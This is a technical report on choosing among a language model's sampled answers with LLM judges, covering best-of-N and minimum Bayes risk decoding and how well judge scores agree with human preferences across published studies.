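# Using LLM judges to choose among a model's outputs: whether judge preferences track human preferences well enough to optimise against

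## Background: sampling several answers and letting a judge choose

A large language model can answer the same prompt many times, and some answers will be better than others. In selection by judge, the model generates several candidate answers, a second language model (the judge) scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This mainly requires extra computation per prompt, since the generating model is unchanged and no person reads the candidates to choose between them.

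The practice is common. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) call it a key ingredient of many methods that spend more computation when answering, and note that such schemes have been credited as a major contributor to frontier models' gold-level results at the International Math Olympiad. Developers also use sampling and imperfect checking to choose synthetic training data.

The selection rule maximises the judge's score, which serves here as the utility function. Human preferences don't enter the calculation, so the result is only as good as the match between the judge's scores and what people would have preferred.

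### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary (tens of thousands of them) a raw score, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, offers a useful picture of what happens next. Cut a line of length 1 into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability, and throw a dart at the line. The piece it hits is the next token. That token joins the text so far, the network computes new probabilities, and another dart flies. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

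$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Two runs on the same prompt differ because the model samples each token at random from a probability distribution. An early difference also affects the rest of the answer, since the model conditions every later token on it.

Sampling temperature, $T$, controls how much the runs differ. It divides every logit before the softmax, so a token with logit $z_v$ gets a probability proportional to $\exp(z_v/T)$. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at $T = 1$ would have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. A very low temperature gives near-identical candidates, which leaves a judge little to choose between, while a very high one adds variety but also more bad text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set 1.0 as the default for developers, according to Aboulalaâ.

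Three rules for turning these probabilities into one returned answer matter for what follows.

- **Greedy decoding** takes the most probable token at every step, which gives one answer and needs no judge:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v}\; p(v \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1})$$

- **Best-of-N** samples $N$ candidates, scores each on its own with a utility function $u$, and returns the highest scorer:

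$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i}\; u(x, y_i)$$

- **MBR decoding** (minimum Bayes risk) scores each candidate against the other candidates, which stand in for a human-written model answer, and returns the one with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i}\; \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} u(x, y_i, y_j)$$

The usual baseline is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. It tends to produce flat text, can fall into loops, and can miss the most probable complete answer, because the best token at each step need not lead to the highest product of token probabilities. A deeper problem is that probability measures how typical a continuation is, and basic training on text includes no term for whether a statement is true or whether anyone would like it. Later training on human feedback shifts the probabilities towards answers that people rate highly, so a modern chat model's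 own distribution carries some information about preferences. Best-of-N and MBR decoding add a score from outside that distribution.

### Judges and reward models

People could supply that score, but paying them is expensive. For *AlpacaEval*, an automatic benchmark described below, crowdworkers cost about $300 per thousand comparisons, while the GPT-4 judge cost $13.60. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE cost almost nothing, but they count words shared with a reference text, which measures quality poorly when a question has many good answers.

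*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges, and most later work keeps its distinctions. A pointwise judge reads one answer and scores it. A pairwise judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Listwise judges, which read a whole set at once, also exist. Pointwise judging scales well, since thirty candidates need thirty calls, whereas comparing every pair needs 435. But a pointwise judge may give the same score to two answers that differ slightly, and its absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

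Either kind of judge can work with or without a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and found that it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand, without seeing the answers. So a reference can help even if no person wrote it, which is the hope behind MBR decoding.

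Any capable general model can act as a judge with the right prompt, but some models, such as Auto-J, JudgeLM and Prometheus, are fine-tuned for the job. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2. This judge takes a prompt, a scoring rubric, a candidate answer and a reference answer, then writes an explanation followed by a score from 1 to 5. It can also score an answer without a reference, which let Wu and colleagues compare best-of-N with MBR decoding using the same judge.

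Scalar reward models do a similar job by different means. A reward model writes nothing. It maps a prompt and an answer to one number, $r(x, y)$, in a single pass through the network. Developers train it on pairs in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives as

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

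Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being chosen over it, and a 2-point lead raises the chance to 88%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that only differences between scores are meaningful, since a single score doesn't correspond to a probability. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would not change the training loss. This is harmless for best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but it makes an average of raw rewards over many prompts hard to interpret.

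Scalar models are fast and stable but give no reasons, while a judge that writes out its reasoning uses more time and compute with every token it generates (*CAMEL*, 2026). The distinction between the two has become less clear since 2023. *RightDiff* (2026) lists a third family beside prompted judges and scalar models: generative reward models, which learn from preference data and write out a judgment before giving a verdict. When used to choose among answers, these are LLM judges with special training.

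### Measuring agreement

Suppose five answers to one prompt get these scores out of 10, from a panel of people and from a judge:

| Answer | People | Judge | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| D | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| E | 9 | 8 | −1 |

Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts on which the judge and people agree. Five answers make ten pairs, and the two columns order nine of them the same way, so agreement is 90%. Published figures depend on how ties are handled. Two judges choosing at random agree 33% of the time if "tie" is a permitted verdict, and 50% of the time if the analyst drops the ties. Zheng and colleagues report both versions, and agreement is much higher in the version without ties.

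Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.84. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks instead of scores, and is 0.90 because only D and E have swapped places. Both ignore a constant offset, so a judge can be uniformly strict and still correlate highly with people. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, points this out and therefore also reports the average size of the error (1.4 points in the table). A constant offset would not affect selection, since D would still come out on top if every judge score were three points lower.

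A system's win rate is the share of comparisons its answers win against a baseline. It measures agreement between the judge and people only when the win rate from the judge's scores is compared with the one from people's scores. If a baseline answer to this prompt scored 5.5 in both columns, the five answers would have a win rate of 40% by people's scores and 60% by the judge's.

The right measure depends on the form of the verdict. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that researchers commonly use correlations for continuous scores and win rates for pairwise choices. For categories, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects percentage agreement for matches expected by chance.

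These numbers don't measure how good the judge's pick is. In the table, the judge picks D, which people score at 6. A random pick would average 5.2, and the best answer, E, scores 9. Even with 90% agreement and a correlation above 0.8, this judge gets only about a fifth of the possible improvement over a random pick.

### Two benchmarks that a judge grades

Much of the evidence on selection by judge comes from two test sets. AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 single-turn instructions, meant to represent what users asked of an early public chatbot, Alpaca. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the procedure. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. An evaluator, also GPT-4 Turbo, then compares the two answers in random order and outputs a probability $f$ that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate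 is the average over instructions:

$$\text{win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(y_{\text{model}}, y_{\text{baseline}}, x)\big]$$

On AlpacaEval, a model tested against itself scores 50%. The default score is now a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both sides' answers were equally long. AlpacaEval's developers recommend it for quick checks during development but advise against using it to decide whether to release a model, partly because automatic evaluators may favour style over factual accuracy.

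MT-Bench is smaller and harder. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and roleplay. Each question has a second turn that builds on the first. For example, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. In the version most relevant here, a judge scores each turn from 1 to 10, and the result is the average over all 160 turns.

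Many experiments therefore use LLM judges both to select outputs and to grade them. Wu and colleagues used Prometheus to select outputs and GPT-4o to grade the selected outputs on both benchmarks. A higher score in that design shows that one model rates another model's choices more highly. Whether people would also prefer those choices depends on how closely the grading judge's preferences match theirs, and on whether the two judges share preferences that people lack.

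### Why picking asks more of a judge than averaging

A judge can score individual answers inaccurately and still rank models well by their benchmark averages. If its errors are independent from prompt to prompt and are typically about one point, the average over 805 prompts will typically be off by only about 0.035 points. Even a shared error, such as general leniency, doesn't change the ranking if it raises all the models' scores equally.

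The same errors have a different effect when the judge's scores are used to select an answer, because a high score can come from high quality or from a large overestimate. Answer D in the table won because the judge's largest error was in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysis in general. If you choose the option with the highest estimated value, you should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased.

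Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of the disappointment for best-of-N. Let $V$ be the variance of the judge's error, $\lambda$ the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality, and $m_N$ the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The score of the selected answer then exceeds its true quality by, on average,

$$\sqrt{V(1 - \lambda)}\; m_N$$

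The factor $m_N$ is about 1.0 for four candidates and 2.0 for thirty. With an error variance of 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, picking the best of thirty raises the judge's score by roughly 2.9 points over a random pick and true quality by half that. With $\lambda = 0$, the candidates are equally good and only the errors differ, so picking the best raises the judge's score but not true quality.

This is the favourable case, because it assumes that the judge's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality. Under that assumption, more candidates keep helping as long as $\lambda$ is above zero. A judge with a systematic preference, say for long answers, is a worse problem, because selection will then favour length on every prompt and averaging over prompts will not remove the bias.

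Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, warns that a single overall correlation can be adequate for comparing models across many prompts, but teams often assume it also justifies optimising against the judge. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The same judge may still have a good overall correlation because it can tell prompts that get good answers from prompts that get bad ones.

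Early results on harder tasks are similar. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, found that judges were less accurate at picking the sound piece of work from a set that also held four to seven flawed versions than from a pair. Some of the drop is expected, because a judge that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the sound version over five flawed ones only 59% of the time if its errors were independent. But the same drop would affect a system that relies on best-of-N. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of coding and tool-use tasks, sampled up to 16 attempts per task from Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The chance that at least one attempt was correct kept rising with the number of attempts, but the chance of returning a correct one stayed lower, whether the models chose among their own attempts or GPT-5 acted as an outside judge.

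## How MBR decoding turns a judge into a measure of consensus

Best-of-N gives each candidate one score, so a single large overestimate can decide which answer the user gets. MBR decoding reduces that risk by using more judge calls. It scores each candidate using the model's other answers as references, then picks the one that scores best. Whether people would also prefer that candidate depends on both the judge and the samples.

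### The algorithm and its cost

For one prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Sample $N$ candidates from the generating model.
2. Have the judge score the first candidate $N-1$ times, with a different one of the other candidates as the pseudo-reference each time.
3. Average those scores.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and return the one with the highest average.

These steps approximate a rule from decision theory, the maximisation of expected utility:

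$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[u(x, y, y')\big] = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, u(x, y, y')$$

MBR decoding treats the model's probability for each possible answer $y'$ as the probability that $y'$ is the ideal answer, then picks the answer with the highest expected score. Computing the expected score or finding the best answer exactly is impossible because the set of possible answers is unlimited. The method therefore estimates the expected score by averaging over sampled answers (a Monte Carlo approximation) and searches only the sampled candidates.

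The candidates and the references can come from different sets of samples. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a hypothesis set, which supplies the candidates, from an evidence set, which supplies the references. The hypothesis set should contain only good answers, while the evidence set should represent everything the model might write.

With $N$ candidates, MBR needs $N(N-1)$ judge calls, so thirty candidates require 870 calls, compared with 30 for best-of-N. A developer can't halve the number by scoring each pair once, because an LLM judge may score A against B differently from B against A. Wu and colleagues found that this quadratic step caused most of the extra running time even with 12 candidates.

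In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) looked for ways to reduce the computation MBR decoding needs. Scoring 405 candidate translations against one another took 164,025 evaluations per sentence. Scoring 1,005 candidates against 100 references took 100,500 and gave better translations, by the metric they were optimising, in all three language pairs. They also tried using a fast metric to discard most candidates before comparing the rest with a slower one.

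### From speech recognition to open-ended answers

MBR is much older than LLM judges. Researchers used it in parsing and speech recognition in the 1990s and in machine translation from the early 2000s. Interest revived when researchers found that a neural translation system's most probable translation was often too short, or even empty. Such a system spreads its probability over a huge number of similar, acceptable translations, so each has a tiny probability and a bad translation can be more probable than any of them.

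*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz, 2020) proposed sampling 30 translations and scoring each by its average similarity to the others, which serve as references. An empty string resembles none of the others, so it scores low however probable it is.

The utility function in this work was a translation metric, which compares a translation with a reference. Early systems used BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and later ones used neural networks such as COMET, trained to predict human ratings. MBR decoding then spread to summarisation and image captioning. Wu and colleagues applied it to open-ended instructions, using LLM judges as the utility function.

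A method that many people know under another name also belongs to this family. In self-consistency, a model works through a problem several times and returns the most common final answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR with the utility

$$u(y, y') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{ans}(y) = \text{ans}(y') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\text{ans}(y)$ is the final answer taken from the text $y$. Each candidate's average is then the share of other samples with the same final answer, so the highest average goes to the majority answer (or the most common one, if none has a majority). MBR with a judge extends this vote to essays and advice, where no two samples match exactly and agreement is a matter of degree.

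### Why pair MBR with a judge?

LLM judges agree better with people when they have a human-written reference, but a system answering a new prompt has none. Wu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and use pseudo-references to get around it. As described above, GPT-4 had a lower error rate on maths when it could compare with its own earlier solution, which gives some reason to think this can work. A pseudo-reference helps less, though, because it is another sample and may contain the same mistake as the candidate.

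Here is an invented example. A user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Candidates A, B and C all say ten to twelve minutes, with B the clearest. Candidate D is beautifully written and says four minutes. The judge scores from 1 to 5, and each row gives one candidate's scores against the others:

| Candidate | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average | Score without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
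| A | – | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| B | 5 | – | 4 | 3 | **4.0** | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | – | 2 | 3.0 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 2.3 | **5** |

Best-of-N uses the last column and returns D, because the judge scored D highly for its prose and missed the error. MBR returns B. The error in D's "four minutes" is easier to detect next to an answer that says eleven minutes, and the judge marks D down in all three comparisons. D also lowers the scores of the three correct answers when it serves as their reference, but it supplies only one of the three scores in each average.

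### What averaging removes and what it leaves

A simple model shows when this helps. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real judge. Write the score of candidate $i$ against reference $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the quality people would see, $b_i$ is a bias that belongs to the candidate (say, the judge's liking for its length or tone), and $e_{ij}$ is noise that belongs to the single comparison. If the noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average over the $N-1$ references is

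$$\bar{s}_i = q_i + b_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}, \qquad \text{with noise variance } \frac{\sigma^2}{N-1}$$

The noise shrinks as references are added, while $b_i$ appears in every comparison and survives whole.

Now suppose that quality, bias and noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 1 and 2 across candidates. Choosing among thirty candidates by one score each gives an answer that is on average 1.02 points better than a random pick. Averaging over 29 references raises the gain to 1.42. A judge with neither bias nor noise would reach 2.04, but the bias would limit the gain to 1.44 even with infinitely many references.

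In practice, the references all come from one model, so a mistake that most of them share distorts most of the comparisons in the same direction, and averaging can't remove it. Giving the judge a reference also changes the bias term. In the egg example, the references reduced the judge's bias towards good prose, but references can also introduce a bias towards whatever the model usually writes.

More varied samples should make the errors less alike. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (Heineman, Dou and Xu, 2024) sampled candidates using many different wordings of the same request. For code, its utility measured whether candidate programs gave the same outputs when run. With 20 candidates, CodeLlama 13B solved 43.3% of coding problems using one wording and 48.2% using several. GPT-4 improved only from 81.7% to 82.9%. These results were scored by testing the code, so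 a judge's preferences could not inflate them, though varied wordings may also have produced better candidates to choose from.

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, give an exact identity that needs no assumption of independence. If people rate candidate $i$ at $h_i$, then

$$(h_i - \bar{s}_i)^2 = \underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_j\,(h_i - s_{ij})^2}_{\text{error of single comparisons}} \;-\; \underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_j\,(\bar{s}_i - s_{ij})^2}_{\text{spread of the comparisons}}$$

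Suppose candidate B has scores of 5, 4 and 3, and people rate it at 3. The individual comparisons have a mean squared error of 5/3. Subtracting their spread of 2/3 gives 1, the squared error of the average score. Kamigaito and colleagues call the first term "bias" and the second "diversity". Their "bias" is broader than $b_i$ above because it includes the noise of each comparison. Disagreement between comparisons is therefore useful only to the extent that their errors cancel.

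In one set of experiments, going from 4 to 64 pseudo-references raised the score on an image-captioning test from 42.9 to 48.6, but raised the English–German translation score only from 85.7 to 85.9. The metric that chose the outputs also graded them, so these figures can't show whether people would have noticed a difference.

Translation research offers clearer examples of bias that averaging does not remove. Bertsch and colleagues report that MBR with BLEU favours short sentences, and that MBR with COMET produces more errors in names and numbers, to which COMET is not sensitive enough. Adding references does not help if the metric fails to penalise a wrong number in every comparison.

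An answer with high consensus is good only if the utility tracks what people prefer, as Wu and colleagues also stress. They suggest two reasons why MBR might beat best-of-N, but leave the question open. MBR may smooth out the judge's mistakes, and the judge may be weak without a reference. Averaging repeated reference-free scores would help separate these explanations, because it smooths random noise without supplying a reference.

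### Error bounds

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a limit on how far MBR can fall short. They define regret as the gap between the best possible answer and the selected one, both scored by their expected utility against the references that people would write. With utilities between 0 and 1 and $n$ samples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

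$$\text{Regret} \le 3\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n} \;+\; 36\sqrt{d\ln d}\,/\,n \;+\; 2W$$

Here $d \ge 4$ is the number of dimensions in which the utility represents a text, and $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the model's distribution of answers lies from the human one. The first term falls with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The last term doesn't depend on $n$, and neither does the error term that a further result adds for an imperfect utility. As in the illustration above, drawing more samples reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a fault in the judge or in the model's distribution of answers.

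The bound is too large to help decide how many candidates to draw. At $n = 30$ and 95% confidence, its first term alone is 0.95, and regret can't exceed 1. Even with $d = 4$ dimensions and a model that matches people perfectly, the whole bound doesn't drop below 1 until about 150 samples, and real text representations have hundreds of dimensions. Ichihara and colleagues have not proved that the bound is tight, so actual regret may be much smaller.

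The proof also assumes that the utility is an inner product of two text representations. That excludes COMET and any judge whose scores change when the candidate and reference are swapped, as in the egg table. The result applies to LLM judges at best by analogy.

### Where consensus picks the wrong answer

If three of the four egg answers had said four minutes, the same procedure would have favoured the error, unless the judge's own knowledge of eggs outweighed the references. Self-consistency has no such safeguard because it only counts matching answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over three samples 35%, and a majority vote over 31 samples only 13%. More sampling makes the result worse even though the utility never misjudges whether two answers match.

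High agreement is therefore no proof of correctness. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, express this as an inequality for questions with one true answer. The average distance from the model's samples to the MBR choice is never larger than their average distance to the truth, because MBR picks the answer with the smallest average distance to the samples. Suppose distance is 0 for matching answers and 1 otherwise. If seven samples in ten give one answer but the truth is an answer that only two gave, the average distance is 0.3 to the MBR choice and 0.8 to the truth. Widespread disagreement does, however, guarantee that many samples are wrong.

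A judge that scores each answer on its own can pick a correct answer that only a minority of the samples give, if it is accurate enough. In *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice between best-of-N and MBR depends on how good the generating model is relative to the reward model. They also propose a way to combine reward scores with consensus, which is discussed later in this report.

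MBR can also reject the best answer for being unusual. Bertsch and colleagues describe outliers as risky because they may be much better or much worse than the consensus. In translation an outlier is usually a mistake, which MBR is meant to avoid. With open-ended prompts it may be the only answer that points out a false premise in the question, or the only funny joke. It would score poorly against twenty-nine ordinary references, while a generic answer would score tolerably well against every one of them.

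*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) found a related problem in tutoring and peer review, where experts often disagree about the right approach. A cautious rule, which picks the output with the best worst-case score over a set of plausible teaching strategies or review scores, could make results worse by favouring generic text. Rules that averaged over the possibilities tended to do better. This is mildly encouraging for MBR, which also averages, but the paper's rules compare an output with a strategy or a review score, while MBR compares whole outputs with each other. The paper notes that a utility for comparing two whole outputs is often hard to define.

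When a prompt allows several different kinds of good answer, the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others may fall between those kinds. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt tells the model to write either troubleshooting steps or a warranty email, but not both. Of six candidates, two are lists of steps, three are emails and one mixes the two formats. Standard MBR, with the learned similarity metric BLEURT as its utility, picks the mixture, the only candidate that breaks the instruction.

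For example, suppose two answers of the same kind score 0.8 against each other, answers of different kinds score 0.2, and the mixture scores 0.6 against everything. Each email then averages 0.52, each list of steps 0.40, and the mixture 0.60. MBR decoding picks the mixture, which nobody asked for, because it is moderately similar to every reference.

To measure how common the problem is, Eikema and colleagues generated 350,000 answers to 3,000 prompts and dialogues, with equal numbers of each kind of answer for every prompt. The kinds differed in format (such as a list or a paragraph), in emotion, or in purpose (such as a question or an offer). They then checked whether MBR's choice from all the answers matched its choice from only the answers of the same kind. The two matched in 48.3% of cases with BLEURT and 36.3% with BERTScore, another similarity metric. The test assumes that a good answer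 should be the best of its kind, which is reasonable for formats but less so for a factual question where "it could be either" is the honest reply.

Their three fixes all reduce the influence of references of a different kind:

- a cut-off, which gives no credit for similarity below a threshold;
- clustering, which groups the candidates by kind and runs MBR within the largest group;
- structure embeddings, which weight each comparison by how alike the two answers are in kind.

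Clustering raised the share of best-of-kind choices by 37 percentage points with BERTScore and 28 with BLEURT, and structure embeddings did slightly better. The cut-off raised it by only 12 and 6 points, respectively.

The evidence that users would get better answers is weaker. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the cut-off raised the win rate of a 13-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, a difference of 11 out of 80 questions. On the full two-turn version, the cut-off did slightly worse than standard MBR, and on AlpacaEval none of the fixes changed the win rate by more than half a percentage point. Prometheus graded all of these comparisons, and a 90% win rate over GPT-4o for such a small model is hard to believe as a measure of what people would prefer. Eikema and colleagues tested only similarity metrics as utilities. An LLM judge that reads the prompt could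 notice that the mixed reply breaks the instruction, so it may be less prone to this failure.

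## How closely judges agree with people and with GPT-4

Most of the evidence on whether judges share people's preferences comes from agreement studies, in which people and a judge rate the same answers. The headline figures are high, but some leave out the hardest cases, and others compare the judge with another model instead of people.

### GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench

The best-known result is from Zheng and colleagues in 2023, who collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

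| Agreement between | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The widely quoted figure of "over 80%" excludes ties, and dropping them removed 36% of the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and people. Dropping ties raises agreement even more for weaker judges. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, GPT-3.5's agreement with visitors rose from 54% with ties to 83% without them, while GPT-4's rose from 64% to 87%. A system that selects answers can't drop ties, because it has to return an answer.

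Matching individual people more often than they match each other is also easier than it sounds, because any one person sometimes holds a minority view. Suppose that on every pair each person picks the more popular answer with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 81% when $p$ is about 0.89. A judge that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with a random person 89% of the time. That is the highest possible ceiling. If people were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be only 81%. GPT-4's 85% falls between these values, so it may have had little room left for improvement on this test.

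Agreement without ties rose from about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The candidates in best-of-N all come from one model, so they probably resemble the evenly matched pairs. Within-prompt correlation directly measures agreement on such candidates.

People's votes can also change. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's judgment. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably missed something and others may have been swayed by a confident explanation, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

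### Prometheus 2, and what agreement with GPT-4 is worth

Wu and colleagues' main judge, the 7B version of Prometheus 2, is much smaller than GPT-4. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) report in *Prometheus 2* how well the judge's scores correlate with those of people and other models. The table below gives Pearson correlations from tests in which each judge saw a reference answer. The last column shows a late-2023 version of GPT-4 for comparison.

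| Test set | Whose scores the judge should match | Prometheus 2 (7B) | Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Bench | GPT-4 | 0.666 | 0.685 | – |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 0.548 | 0.665 | – |
| FLASK | GPT-4 | 0.617 | 0.659 | – |
| Feedback Bench | An older GPT-4 | 0.882 | 0.898 | 0.753 |
| FLASK | People | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.679 |
| BiGGen Bench | People | 0.455 | 0.472 | 0.599 |

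Only the last two rows involve people, and the correlations there are far below the 0.88 on Feedback Bench, the test portion of a dataset used to train Prometheus. Kim and colleagues also tested the judges on pairs of answers with human votes. Without ties, the 7B judge agreed with people on 75% of pairs in HHH Alignment (a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), 71% in MT-Bench and 75% in Auto-J's test set. GPT-4 reached 91%, 80% and 83%.

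Agreement with GPT-4 is weaker evidence than agreement with people because Prometheus learned from feedback that GPT-4 wrote. If GPT-4 overrates confident prose, a judge trained on its verdicts will learn to overrate it too, and this shared mistake will raise the correlation between them. The table fits this explanation. On Feedback Bench, the small judge matched the older GPT-4 better than the newer GPT-4 did, yet the newer GPT-4 matched people better on both human-rated sets. The contrast is starker for the first version of Prometheus, whose 7B model had a correlation of 0.847 with GPT-4 on Feedback Bench and 0.348 with people on FLASK.

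A correlation with GPT-4 guarantees surprisingly little about people. Write $J$ for the judge, $G$ for GPT-4 and $H$ for people. The three correlations must satisfy

$$\big|\, r_{JH} - r_{JG}\, r_{GH} \,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{(1 - r_{JG}^2)(1 - r_{GH}^2)}$$

On FLASK, the 7B Prometheus judge has a correlation of 0.617 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 has a correlation of 0.679 with people. Those two figures are consistent with a correlation between the judge and people of anywhere from −0.16 to nearly 1, so human ratings were needed to measure it. The measured value was 0.545. It would have been 0.42 if the judge's scores were related to people's only through GPT-4's, so Prometheus was probably more than a noisy copy of GPT-4.

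Different models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 wrong verdicts by an automatic grader, Jev Noul, on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

A judge trained on human ratings avoids copying GPT-4 but inherits the labellers' biases and inconsistencies, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out. Trained judges also tend to do worse on data unlike their training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found that these judges did very well on their own test sets but could not replace GPT-4 in general, because new tasks will always fall outside the training data. This seriously limits their use for selecting outputs,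 since users' prompts are more varied than any training set.

### Agreement across twenty tasks

MT-Bench covers only chat. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already judged. GPT-4o, the strongest overall, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 with human ratings on graded scales and an average Cohen's kappa of 0.28 on categorical judgements.

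The results behind these averages vary widely. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.82 for ratings of reasoning on school maths problems, but 0.22 for English–German translations from a 2023 competition. Its kappa was 0.84 on a test of which answer follows an instruction, 0.01 on medical safety and −0.24 on one set of conversations rated for safety. Agreement on safety was low partly because models often refused to give a rating or wrote an explanation instead, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid replies with random labels. Asking models to reason step by step before the verdict did not consistently improve the results.

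For datasets with several ratings per item, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated an upper bound on agreement from how well a single person matches the group. GPT-4o exceeded that bound on recipes (0.78 against 0.65), nearly reached it on news summaries (0.59 against 0.62) and fell far short on one set of chat replies (0.26 against 0.56). The bound is useful for comparison, but a judge can exceed it because the judge may track the group's average better than any one member does.

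Every model also agreed with people less on machine-written text than on human-written text. Choosing among a model's outputs involves only machine-written text, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. But the two kinds of text mostly came from different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

### Questions with a checkable answer

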